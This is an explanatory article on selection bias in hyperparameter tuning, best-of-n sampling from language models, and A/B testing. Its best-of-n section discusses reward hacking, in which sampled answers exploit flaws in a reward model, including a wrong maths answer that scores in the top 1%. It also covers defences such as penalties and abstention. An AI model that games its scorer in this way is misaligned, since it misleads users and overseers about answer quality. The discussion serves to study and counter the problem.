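Bayesian optimization looks for more configurations like those that scored well, which could make overtuning worse than in random search. Schneider and colleagues compared two Bayesian optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search over 250 configurations. Both overtuned slightly more often, but by about a quarter less when they did. The amount may have been smaller because these optimizers fit a smooth curve through the noisy scores, which averages out some of the luck. Nagler and colleagues found that both generally beat random search on test data.

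### Testing the remedies

The most dependable remedy is to measure each configuration better. Compared with a single holdout split, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by 25%, and repeating it five times with different splits lowered them by 38%. In the runs that used ROC AUC, five-fold cross-validation also reduced test regret, the gap between the chosen configuration and the best one tried, by 0.7 points, and the repeated version reduced it by 0.9. The repeated version trains 25 models per configuration instead of five, but most of the benefit comes from the first five.

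Nagler and colleagues studied a method that takes less compute and draws a new random split for every configuration. Using the same split for all candidates makes the comparison fairer, but similar configurations tend to have similar errors on a fixed split, so a whole group of good settings can score badly together. With separate splits, at least one of the good ones is likely to score well. The theory predicts a benefit when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and their errors on a fixed split are only weakly related. When the errors are strongly related, a fixed split shifts all the scores by a similar amount and leaves the ranking intact, so new splits only add noise.

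In Nagler and colleagues' experiments with ROC AUC, reshuffled holdout did about as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation while training a fifth as many models. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which already uses every row for validation, and it usually hurt when the metric was log loss and the dataset was small. Across all metrics and methods, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. With holdout and ROC AUC, however, it lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and reduced test regret by 0.6 points. The winners performed better on test data, even though their validation scores overstated that performance by much more (meta-overfitting rose by 5.5 points).

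Other remedies change how the team picks the winner. Ng proposed choosing a configuration at some percentile of the validation scores instead of the best one, with the percentile depending on how many candidates the data can support before overfitting sets in. According to Schneider and colleagues, this worked well on noisy synthetic data but was often too cautious when there was less noise. A team using a Bayesian optimizer can also choose the configuration with the best predicted score (the posterior mean) instead of the best measured one. This is a form of shrinkage, since the prediction also draws on the results of similar configurations. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that choosing by posterior mean could improve test results further when combined with reshuffling.

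Lévesque also tried re-evaluating the leading configurations on a separate selection set before choosing one. This made the final models worse, because the extra set left less data for training and tuning.

Early stopping helps less than its logic suggests. Makarova and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a sweep should end once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the leading configuration's validation error. When Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO with five-fold cross-validation, the odds of overtuning fell by 42%. But the final test result got worse nearly as often as it got better, because some sweeps stopped before finding a good configuration. The rule's clearer benefit is saving computing time.

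### Why large test sets hold up

Studies of heavily reused test sets are more reassuring. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, contestants submit many models and see each one's score on a public test set, so they can gradually tailor their work to it. Roelofs and colleagues examined these competitions in 2019 and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public test sets, many of which were large. Their study mainly concerns whether scores hold up on new data, which is closer to meta-overfitting than to overtuning. Scores can hold up well overall even when a contestant has chosen the worse of two nearly equal configurations.

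Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested an extreme case by selecting configurations directly on the test set. They trained 36,000 image and language models, with 30 random configurations per sweep. Selecting on the test set instead of validation data raised the reported test accuracy, but in 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark the average increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The top-ranked model never changed when every model was tuned this way, but a model often overtook a rival when it alone was tuned on the test set.

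The same numbers also show how little accuracy was lost by ordinary validation. The increase is the test regret, which is the gap in test accuracy between the best of the 30 configurations and the one that validation data picked. It probably overstates the true loss, because the best test score was partly due to luck. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, the average gap was below 0.2 percentage points for every model. On RTE, a language task with fewer than 3,000 examples, it ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 points. None of these comparisons included a default configuration, so they cannot show how often a sweep ends up worse than the default.

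### Checking the winner against the default

A team can check whether the sweep's winner is worse than the default by comparing the two on fresh data. The comparison takes little compute. In TabBioMed, the default evaluations took 5% of the total running time, and tuning and retraining the chosen configurations took the other 95%.

This check can require a lot of data, though. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at two standard errors takes about 160 fresh cases, but detecting a one-point difference takes about 4,000. The check would therefore catch a large drop in accuracy but miss many small ones. Small datasets, where overtuning is most common, also have the least data to spare, and setting aside 160 cases would use almost a third of a 500-row dataset. Nested cross-validation, which Cawley and Talbot advocated, avoids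 setting data aside permanently. It repeats the entire sweep several times and tests each winner on a part of the data that its sweep never used. This multiplies the computation required, and it evaluates the tuning procedure as a whole instead of a particular winner.

Even with unlimited fresh data, a comparison with the default would catch only the most serious overtuning. In Schneider and colleagues' main figures, about 10% of runs ended below their starting point, while another 30% overtuned but finished no worse than they began. Nearly all of the second group would pass the check. Testing every earlier leader too could find the better configuration, but the fresh data would then become another selection set.

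The team also has to decide how well the winner must do to replace the default. The formula for the best bar, −μ·e²/s², still applies if the sweep's winner is treated as the only candidate and μ is the average true gain from a sweep. Tuning helped more often than it hurt for most models in TabBioMed, so μ is probably positive and the bar is below zero. In that case, the team should return to the default only if the winner does clearly worse on the fresh data. For a model like TabPFNv2.5, μ seems close to zero, and the team could skip the sweep and save most of the computing time.

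## Best-of-n sampling from a language model

Best-of-n sampling holds a new promotion round for every prompt, whereas a hyperparameter sweep chooses one configuration that a team may use for months. A language model, called the reference model, writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The reference model does not change. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the "Pro" versions of chat products often use related techniques to apply extra computation to a query.

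The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Best-of-n returns the top-scoring answer no matter how low its score is, so it is a form of forced replacement. Whether this is harmful depends on what the system would otherwise have done.

### What the winner replaces

The simplest incumbent is a single ordinary draw, the answer the user would have received without selection. Forcing a winner is easy to defend here because the candidates come from the same language model as the incumbent, so they are equally good on average and the proposal bias μ is zero. If the scores contain only independent normal noise, the selection model predicts a true gain for any n above one, and the gain grows with n.

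The system could instead refuse to answer, or refer the question to a person. When the model can't answer a question, most of its attempts are worse than a refusal, so μ is negative and the top-scoring attempt is usually bad. Best-of-n can also do worse than a single attempt if the scorer's errors favour a particular kind of bad answer, because a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer.

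A perfect checker would prevent both problems, because it would find any correct answer among the draws or report that there was none. If 5% of a model's answers are correct, 100 draws include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives proof assistants, answer keys and test suites as examples of checkers, but cautions that most tasks have none and that a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests. Without a perfect checker, selection has to rely on imperfect scores.

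### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection on a model's output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability in an ordinary draw, then average this over the answers that best-of-n returns. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it is at most

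log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives just two answers, equally often, one of which the scorer prefers. The most that best-of-n can do is return the preferred answer every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that the pool rarely contains the same one twice, as with long texts.

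Beirami and colleagues also show that the scorer ranks the selected answer above an ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The table gives both limits and the chance that the pool contains a kind of answer the model produces once in 100 draws.

| n | Upper bound on divergence | Highest possible win rate | Chance that a 1-in-100 answer is in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |
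| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 63% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 92% |

The divergence bound limits how much the output can change, but not how much worse it can get. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a method can move far from the reference model in directions where the scorer is accurate, while a small move can concentrate probability on an exploit the reference model already produces occasionally. For example, raising the probability of one kind of bad answer from 1% to 63% can take a divergence of only 2.3, well within the bound for n = 100.

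A more informative limit for rare answers is that best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this limit in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. At n = 100, an answer that the model gives once in a million draws reaches the user at most once in 10,000 times. The limit offers little protection against an exploit that occurs once in 100 draws, because it allows that exploit to reach the user every time.

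### When every answer in the pool is poor

A reward model trained only on pairs of answers has no natural zero. Adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions, so a high score shows that an answer is better than others but not that it is good enough to use. Best-of-n sampling can therefore return what Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call the "least bad" of many unacceptable options.

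Their remedy is to let the people who compare answers reject all of them. In economics, this is called an outside option. The reward model then learns to estimate

score = log(probability of choosing the answer ÷ probability of rejecting them all).

An answer now scores zero when people are equally likely to accept or reject it. A public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its developers discarded those cases during preprocessing. Rho and Lee warn against dropping even some of the rejections to balance the data. By their formula, dropping half would raise every score by log 2, so an answer that people reject twice as often as they choose it would score zero.

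The test used Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to continue film reviews. A continuation was acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier rated it positive. Under ordinary best-of-n, average quality improved as n grew, but the number of unacceptable continuations with a score above zero rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32.

The winner's curse explains the increase. If 97% of answers to a hard prompt score below zero, at least one of 32 answers scores above zero 62% of the time, often by luck. Rho and Lee compensate by raising the floor with the number of samples. They collect scores on hard prompts and set the floor so that the best of n answers clears it only as often as a single answer clears zero. In their experiment, the floor was 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system draws 16 answers and returns the best if it clears the floor. Otherwise it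 draws 16 more, and if the best of all 32 falls short, it can decline to answer.

Rho and Lee's counts for 2,000 answers make it possible to compare three rules:

| Rule, with up to 32 samples | Unacceptable answers returned | Acceptable answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Always return the top answer | 387 | 0 |
| Return it only if it scores above zero | 210 | 74 |
| Return it only if it clears the rising floor | 63 | 548 |

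The floor at zero blocks 177 unacceptable answers and withholds only 74 acceptable ones. The rising floor blocks about 150 more but withholds another 474 acceptable answers, so it is worth using only if returning a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as withholding a good one. That might be true for a medical service, but probably not for a tool that drafts film reviews. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulated annotators chose exactly as the reward model assumes.

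Another approach is to make refusal one of the candidates. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) starts from 100 legal questions, each with six different sets of retrieved text. When the text cannot answer the question, a response that abstains ranks above any attempt to answer. The comparisons produced 1,220 preference pairs for training. With a scorer like this, best-of-n can return a refusal, but only if the pool contains one, so the system would have to add a refusal whenever the model doesn't write one, much as plus selection keeps the parent in the pool with its offspring.

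Some systems can switch between forced and optional answers. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier chooses among several solutions to a maths problem and abstains below a set threshold. A threshold of zero forces it to answer every question.

All these methods need scores that are higher for good answers than for bad ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested models that check their own answers. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Qwen-7B declined to answer the 20% on which its confidence was lowest. Its error rate on the rest was 27% when the confidence scores came from the self-check and 37% when they came from the average log-likelihood of its answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the self-check made two of the models worse, which can happen when it gives wrong answers relatively high confidence.

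### When a rare answer fools the scorer

Suppose one answer in 100 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores higher than any honest answer. The pool contains at least one such answer about 10% of the time at n = 10 and 63% of the time at n = 100, and whenever it does, an exploiting answer is selected. A score floor can't filter these answers out because their scores are high, and raising the floor would only remove more honest answers.

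Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond's and David's laundry is 100 pounds. One answer, written in numbered steps, calculated Raymond's laundry as half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400, and so gave a difference of 50. The reward model gave this answer a score in the top 1%.

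For this reason, best-of-n can become less accurate as n grows, an effect known as reward-model over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They used the proxies to select answers and treated the gold model's scores as the true scores.

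As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the divergence from the log n formula, the true gain closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Training the proxy on more data led to higher true scores and less over-optimization.

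For independent normal noise, Gao and colleagues derive the same regression to the mean as in the model of one promotion round. Under that formula, the expected true score keeps rising with the measured score, so this kind of noise could not have caused the decline. A decline requires a different pattern of errors, such as large overestimates for a few types of answer.

### Correct and incorrect tails

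For questions with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a simple account of when more samples help. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. In a small pool, the group with the higher average score has the advantage. In a very large pool, the winner comes from the extreme upper tail, where the group with the wider spread has more answers. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, there are four possible phases:

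| Group with the higher average | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy at first | Accuracy with very large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises | Approaches 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls | Recovers and approaches 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises | Falls toward zero |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls | Falls toward zero |

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. An answer that scores 2 is correct 70% of the time, but one that scores 5 is correct only 22% of the time. Beyond a certain point, answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct. A strict floor of 4 would then do harm, since answers scoring above it are correct only 39% of the time, compared with 50%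 for an answer drawn at random.

Yano and colleagues examined 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly from mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They scored the answers with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When scores follow this pattern, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows.

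Their early-stopping rule tries to detect this pattern without knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 draws, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers. If the other distribution has a wider spread, the rule estimates the turnover point at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

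n* = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Sampling stops once the pool has reached n*. Yano and colleagues tested the rule with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. With this model, accuracy often declined as the pool grew. On problems where it declined, the rule was more accurate than standard best-of-n and needed far fewer samples. The rule did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising.

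The turnover point is a rough estimate and can be very sensitive to the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. In the numerical example it is 23, but it would be about 260 if that standard deviation were 1.3 instead of 1.4. With 16 wrong answers among the first 32, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 18% even if every answer is labelled correctly, which is more than the difference between 1.3 and 1.4. The rule also confuses the two groups if wrong answers have the higher average score.

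### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues keep the large pool and change the scores. Their method, which they call caution, is a form of pessimism, because it gives an answer a lower score when its true quality is uncertain. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers from the reference model. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those it trained on and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest value of

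reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested pools of up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the results on the harder maths problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard show how well the method transfers. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

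| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model's high scores there were misleading. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The penalty moved the wrong laundry answer down to 996th out of 1,000, but that answer also lacked the required format for its final result, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it was rated unfamiliar.

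With 512 answers, the predictors with the lowest training error gave an accuracy of 78% to 80%, while simpler ones gave 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become so good at reproducing the features of unusual answers that its errors no longer reveal them.

Pessimism also penalizes excellent answers that happen to be unusual. It can't detect a flaw that regularly benefits ordinary answers, such as a scorer's bias toward length. And it doesn't help when every answer is familiar and poor, because the method still returns a winner every time. A system would need a separate way to decline to pick one.

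### How large the pool should be

Sriraman and Block show that ordinary best-of-n is close to the best possible method with a well-chosen n. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the model according to true preferences. The scorer's error rate is the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it ranks in the wrong order. Selection makes each answer at most n times as likely, so it can multiply this error rate by at most n. A scorer that misranks 1% of ordinary pairs could therefore misrank up to 16% of comparisons involving the winner at n = 16. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain a very good answer. The best n balances these two effects, and no other way of selecting from the same samples and scores can guarantee a result better by more than a logarithmic factor.

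This conclusion depends on using win rate. Huang and colleagues had found in 2025 that best-of-n was suboptimal for the expected true reward, which takes into account how good or bad each answer is. Under win rate, a disastrous answer counts the same as one slightly worse than an ordinary draw, so the theorem gives little reason to trust best-of-n where a single bad answer could cause serious harm.

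Because the best n is hard to know in advance, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that is safer with large pools. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the N/M with the highest scores, where M is fixed. With N = 256 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top 16. If one answer in 100 gets an undeserved top score, best-of-256 returns such an answer 92% of the time and the variant about 16%. The variant's rate stays about the same as N grows. However, the variant ignores any real differences in quality among the top 16, and someone still has to choose M.

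Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the right amount of selection to the amount of data behind the scorer. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is now the number of human comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Selection beyond the point where K matches log M cannot raise this ceiling and risks over-optimization. Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, this means that n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

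They tested the formula on proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, and pools contained up to 8,192 answers. The best true gain closely followed the predicted square root of log M, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Either way, extra data has sharply diminishing returns. Even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt, 500 times as much data raises the theoretical ceiling by less than 40%.

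## Online A/B tests and the case for always shipping the leader

An online A/B test picks the version of a product that everyone will use next, so a mistake lasts longer than in best-of-n sampling, which picks one answer for one person. The company assigns visitors to groups at random. The control group sees the current version (the incumbent), and each other group sees a variant (a candidate), such as a new checkout page or a different ranking algorithm. After a week or two, the company compares the groups on a metric such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy or sign up.

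Many companies follow a margin rule and launch a variant only if it is significantly better than the control. There is also a serious argument for shipping whichever version scored highest, even if its lead is not significant. The scores of launched features are still inflated under that rule, but the inflation may not matter for the decision.

### Inflated totals

Companies use each test result first to decide whether to launch a feature, then to estimate what the launch achieved. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe how business units add up these estimates, for instance over a year, to set priorities and divide resources. The errors don't cancel in the sum because it includes only the tests that came out well.

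Suppose a team tests 100 features that do nothing and launches the ones that beat the control by at least 1.96 standard errors. On average 2.5 features pass, each with an apparent gain of about 2.3 standard errors. The team then reports a total gain of 5.8 standard errors that is entirely due to chance.

Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb proposed a correction for such totals in 2018. Each test, launched or not, adds an expected amount of inflation that depends on how far its true effect lies from the launch threshold. Lee and Shen subtract the sum of these amounts from the total. The true effects are unknown, so they use the measured ones, which makes the correction approximate. With the 100 useless features, it would subtract 10.8 standard errors on average, almost twice the real inflation. For features whose true effect is exactly at the threshold, it would remove only about 70% of the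 inflation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) add in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that the method corrects the total for a group of features but can't estimate how much any single feature's effect is overstated.

Inflated totals can also distort how a company divides resources between product groups, as Ryan Kessler of Amazon warns in *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024). A group that runs small, noisy tests gets more undeserved credit per test than a group that runs large ones.

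Measuring the inflation requires a second, independent result for each feature. Deng and colleagues got one by randomly splitting the traffic of 1,026 experiments run by one product team. They selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half of the traffic, then measured the effects in the second half. If none of the features had any effect, about 103 experiments would have passed by chance. On average, both gains and losses were smaller in the second half. Moderate effects shrank most, while very large ones barely shrank. The shrinkage was also greater in experiments with fewer than 20 million users, since even very large tests can be noisy when the effects are tiny.

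### Shrinkage from past experiments

The shrinkage formula for a single promotion round needs the average and the spread of the true effects. Companies that have run hundreds of tests can estimate both from their own records, an approach called empirical Bayes. Kessler shows that the estimated total effect of launched features is then unbiased if the assumed distribution of true effects is correct. Andrew Gelman recommended a related method, multilevel modeling, in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, his comment on Airbnb's work.

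That condition is hard to meet, because true effects rarely follow a normal distribution closely. In Deng and colleagues' experience, 70% to 80% of changes to a mature product don't affect a metric like revenue, and another 10% barely affect it. A few changes have large effects. A normal distribution fitted to such data shrinks every result by the same proportion, which is too little for the many changes with no effect and too much for the few with large ones. Deng and colleagues therefore combined three components: effects of exactly zero, small effects from a normal distribution, and large effects from a distribution with heavier tails.

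Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, let the amount of shrinkage depend on the measured effect. When the average effect is zero, ordinary shrinkage multiplies every measured effect by s²/(s² + e²). Their hybrid method replaces s² with (measured effect² + s²)/4. If s² and e² both equal 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every measured effect, turning a gain of 2 into 1 and a gain of 6 into 3. The hybrid method turns 2 into 1.1 and 6 into 5.4.

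Both groups tested their methods against second measurements of the same experiments. Deng and colleagues used the other half of each experiment's traffic, and Mudd and colleagues used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples.

| Results tested | Error removed by ordinary shrinkage | Error removed by the flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, user engagement, 68 significant results | 14% | 48% |
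| Microsoft, page-loading time, 75 significant results | 16% | 43% |
| Meta, 167 repeated experiments | 12% | 21% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the Microsoft rows cover only significant results and use a different measure of error. The second measurements were also noisy, so even a perfect method could not have removed all the error. In the Microsoft data, the usual 95% confidence intervals were right for only about 81% of the significant results, while the intervals from the three-part method were right for 94% to 95%.

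A team with no past tests to learn from can still roughly correct a measured effect. Deng and colleagues guess the odds that a change has any effect, then use a known limit on how much a given p-value can raise those odds. With prior odds of one to seven, their correction shrinks the measured effect to about a quarter of its size at a p-value of 0.05 and about half at 0.01. They found this nearly as accurate as some methods that learn from hundreds of past tests.

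Shrinkage doesn't correct for every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a team that tests one change to a recommendation system several times and uses only the runs that passed. The team would have to include the failed runs or model the selection explicitly.

### Why the leader can be the right choice

None of this shows that the companies launched the wrong features. Suppose a company must launch one of two designs for a new page, has no reason to expect either to be better, and would lose as much by wrongly choosing one as the other. The design with the higher conversion rate in the test is then more likely to be the better one, however small its lead. A difference that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence, but without it the company would have to choose at random.

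The winner's curse doesn't affect this argument. If both groups are the same size, shrinkage pulls both scores toward the same average by the same factor, so the order stays the same. (With groups of very different sizes, the order can change, because the noisier score shrinks more.)

The economist Charles Manski calls this the empirical success rule: choose the treatment with the highest average outcome in the trial. It does well even without any assumption about how the true effects are distributed. If the better version leads by a true difference D and the standard error of the measured difference is E, the expected loss from choosing the wrong one is

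D × (probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D/E).

The expected loss from always shipping the leader is small when the true difference between the versions, D, is small, because a mistake hardly matters, and when D is large, because a mistake is unlikely. At worst it is 0.17E, where E is the standard error of the measured difference. A rule that keeps a default version unless the other is better by a one-sided test at the 5% level can lose up to 0.84E, about five times as much, because it often misses real improvements. Aleksey Tetenov calculated in 2012 that such a test minimizes the worst-case loss only for someone who minds a loss from a wrong switch 102 times as much as an equal loss from a missed improvement, and few companies would weigh the two that way when choosing the colour of a button.

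Elea Feit and Ron Berman's *Test & Roll* (2019) extends the argument to the size of the test. A company expects N visitors in total. It shows each of two versions to n of them, then rolls out the leader to everyone else. A larger test makes a better choice more likely but leaves fewer visitors to benefit from it. In the model of one promotion round, the leader of two candidates is better than a random pick by 0.56·s²/√(s² + e²) on average, and e² is the variance of one visitor's outcome divided by n. Multiplying this gain by the N − 2n remaining visitors and finding the maximum gives

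n = √(rN/4 + (3r/4)²) − 3r/4,

where r is the variance of one visitor's outcome divided by s². The best test size grows roughly with the square root of the audience, so a site with 100 times as many visitors needs a test only about ten times as large.

Feit and Berman's website example has 100,000 visitors and an average conversion rate of 68%. True rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table compares the best test size with a conventional one, chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.36 percentage points. In both cases the company deploys the leader.

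| Test | Visitors per version | Chance of choosing the worse version | Extra conversions compared with a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test & Roll | 2,284 | 10% | 1,536 |
| Conventional size | 18,468 | 4% | 1,060 |

Knowing the better version from the start would add 1,693 conversions, so the small test achieves 91% of the possible gain. The conventional test picks the worse version less often but shows it to 18,468 people while the test runs.

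About 46% of the small tests would end without a significant difference. Suppose one of them finds 69.0% for version A and 68.2% for version B, which gives a p-value of 0.56. Analysts would conventionally call this result inconclusive. Under the example's assumptions, A still has a 71% chance of being better, and choosing it over B has an expected gain of 0.7 points.

### Correcting the estimate and choosing the version

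Berman and colleagues tested how well statistical corrections serve each purpose. Their seven targets were regret and three measures each for the selective curse (relative to the winner's own true value) and the global curse (relative to the best option's true value): average bias, squared error and the reliability of confidence intervals. Some of their simulations used figures from the testing platform Optimizely, with two to ten versions and 5,700 visitors in total.

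No method was best for all seven. On the Optimizely figures, cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions. It picks a winner on one half of the data, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Empirical Bayes shrinkage mostly had the lowest squared error, and a method that Berman and colleagues developed gave the most reliable intervals. When one version was far better than the other, the uncorrected score was generally good enough.

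Picking the variant with the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret throughout. Setting aside half the data for an unbiased estimate makes the choice worse, because it then rests on half as many visitors. The worst-case loss rises by a factor of √2, from 0.17 to 0.24 of the full test's standard error. Some corrections adjust only the reported number, but they usually make it more variable, which may make it harder for a company to tell whether a variant is worth the cost of replacing the control.

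A company can avoid this trade-off by using all the data to choose and a shrunken estimate to report.

### Where the argument stops

The empirical success rule compares only the versions in the test. In Feit and Berman's example, the leader is on average 1.6 points better than a random pick. If the average new design is 2 points worse than the existing page, and the company leaves that page out of the test, the leader will on average be 0.4 points worse than the page it replaces. Adding the existing page as a control solves this only if the company is willing to keep that page.

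When the test includes a control, the assumption that neither version deserves favour also becomes doubtful, because a mature page has already beaten many challengers. The threshold formula −μ·e²/s² gives the measured gain at which a launch breaks even. This threshold is higher if most ideas do harm than if most do nothing, and data from Optimizely suggest that most do nothing. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte, 2022) examined 2,766 experiments on the platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. As a result, between 18% and 25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level came from changes that did nothing.

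Launching a change that has no effect does not lower conversions, so useless launches are a weak argument against shipping the leader. In later simulations, Berman and colleagues put the share of useless versions at 82%. The other 18% have effects that average −0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 8 points. For one variant and a control with 2,850 visitors each, the measured gain needed to break even is less than 0.01 points. If switching costs nothing, the company should launch almost any variant that measures better than the control, even though most of those launches will achieve nothing.

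However, switching usually takes work, since engineers have to maintain the new code and users have to learn the new design. If that burden offsets half a point of conversion, the break-even gain in the same example rises to about 2.6 points, or two standard errors, which is close to the conventional significance threshold. A strict margin rule can therefore make sense for a company whose ideas mostly have no effect, because it avoids the work of useless changes. A headline that runs for one day involves almost no such work, so the leader should ship.

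Either rule can lead a company to ship a change that causes harm the metric doesn't measure. A page that tricks visitors into subscribing may win on conversions and lose customers months later. Companies try to prevent this with guardrail metrics, such as app crashes or complaints, which can block a launch regardless of the main result. Guardrails catch only harms that someone thought to measure, which also matters for OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, discussed later.

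### Many small tests

Test & Roll assumes that true effects are normally distributed. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues asked how a company should divide a fixed number of users among many ideas when a few are far better than the rest. The answer depends on a tail exponent α. When x is large, the chance that an idea's effect exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, so very large effects are more common when α is lower.

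A test with n users can reliably detect only effects larger than about 1/√n. If untested ideas aren't worth launching, the expected value of a small test therefore grows roughly as n^((α − 1)/2). When α is 5, halving the users cuts a test's value by three quarters, so one full-size test is better than two half-size ones. When α is 2, halving the users cuts the value by only 29%, so two half-size tests are worth 41% more than one full-size test. The two options are equal at α = 3. Azevedo and colleagues found tails far fatter than that in experiments from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which favours many small tests.

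This supports running small tests, but not forced replacement. In the model, the company launches an idea only if its expected value after the test is positive. When the average idea is slightly harmful and the tests are small, most ideas fail this condition, and the gain comes from the rare idea that clearly passes. A company that had to launch something from every test would lose much of this benefit.

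Other researchers disagree about how strict the significance threshold should be. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) cite Sudijono and colleagues, who favour much looser thresholds, and Kohavi and Chen, who favour stricter ones where false discoveries are expensive. Chou and colleagues suggest that a company compare the rules by applying each one to its own past experiments and adding up what the chosen versions achieved.

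Adding up the results at face value would repeat the winner's curse at a higher level. Adding more experiments doesn't reduce this bias, but adding more users to each one does. Chou and colleagues instead use cross-validation. They split each experiment's users into parts, apply the rule to all but one part, and measure the chosen version on the part left out. The estimate is slightly too low because the rule has less data than it would in practice, but using more parts reduces this error.

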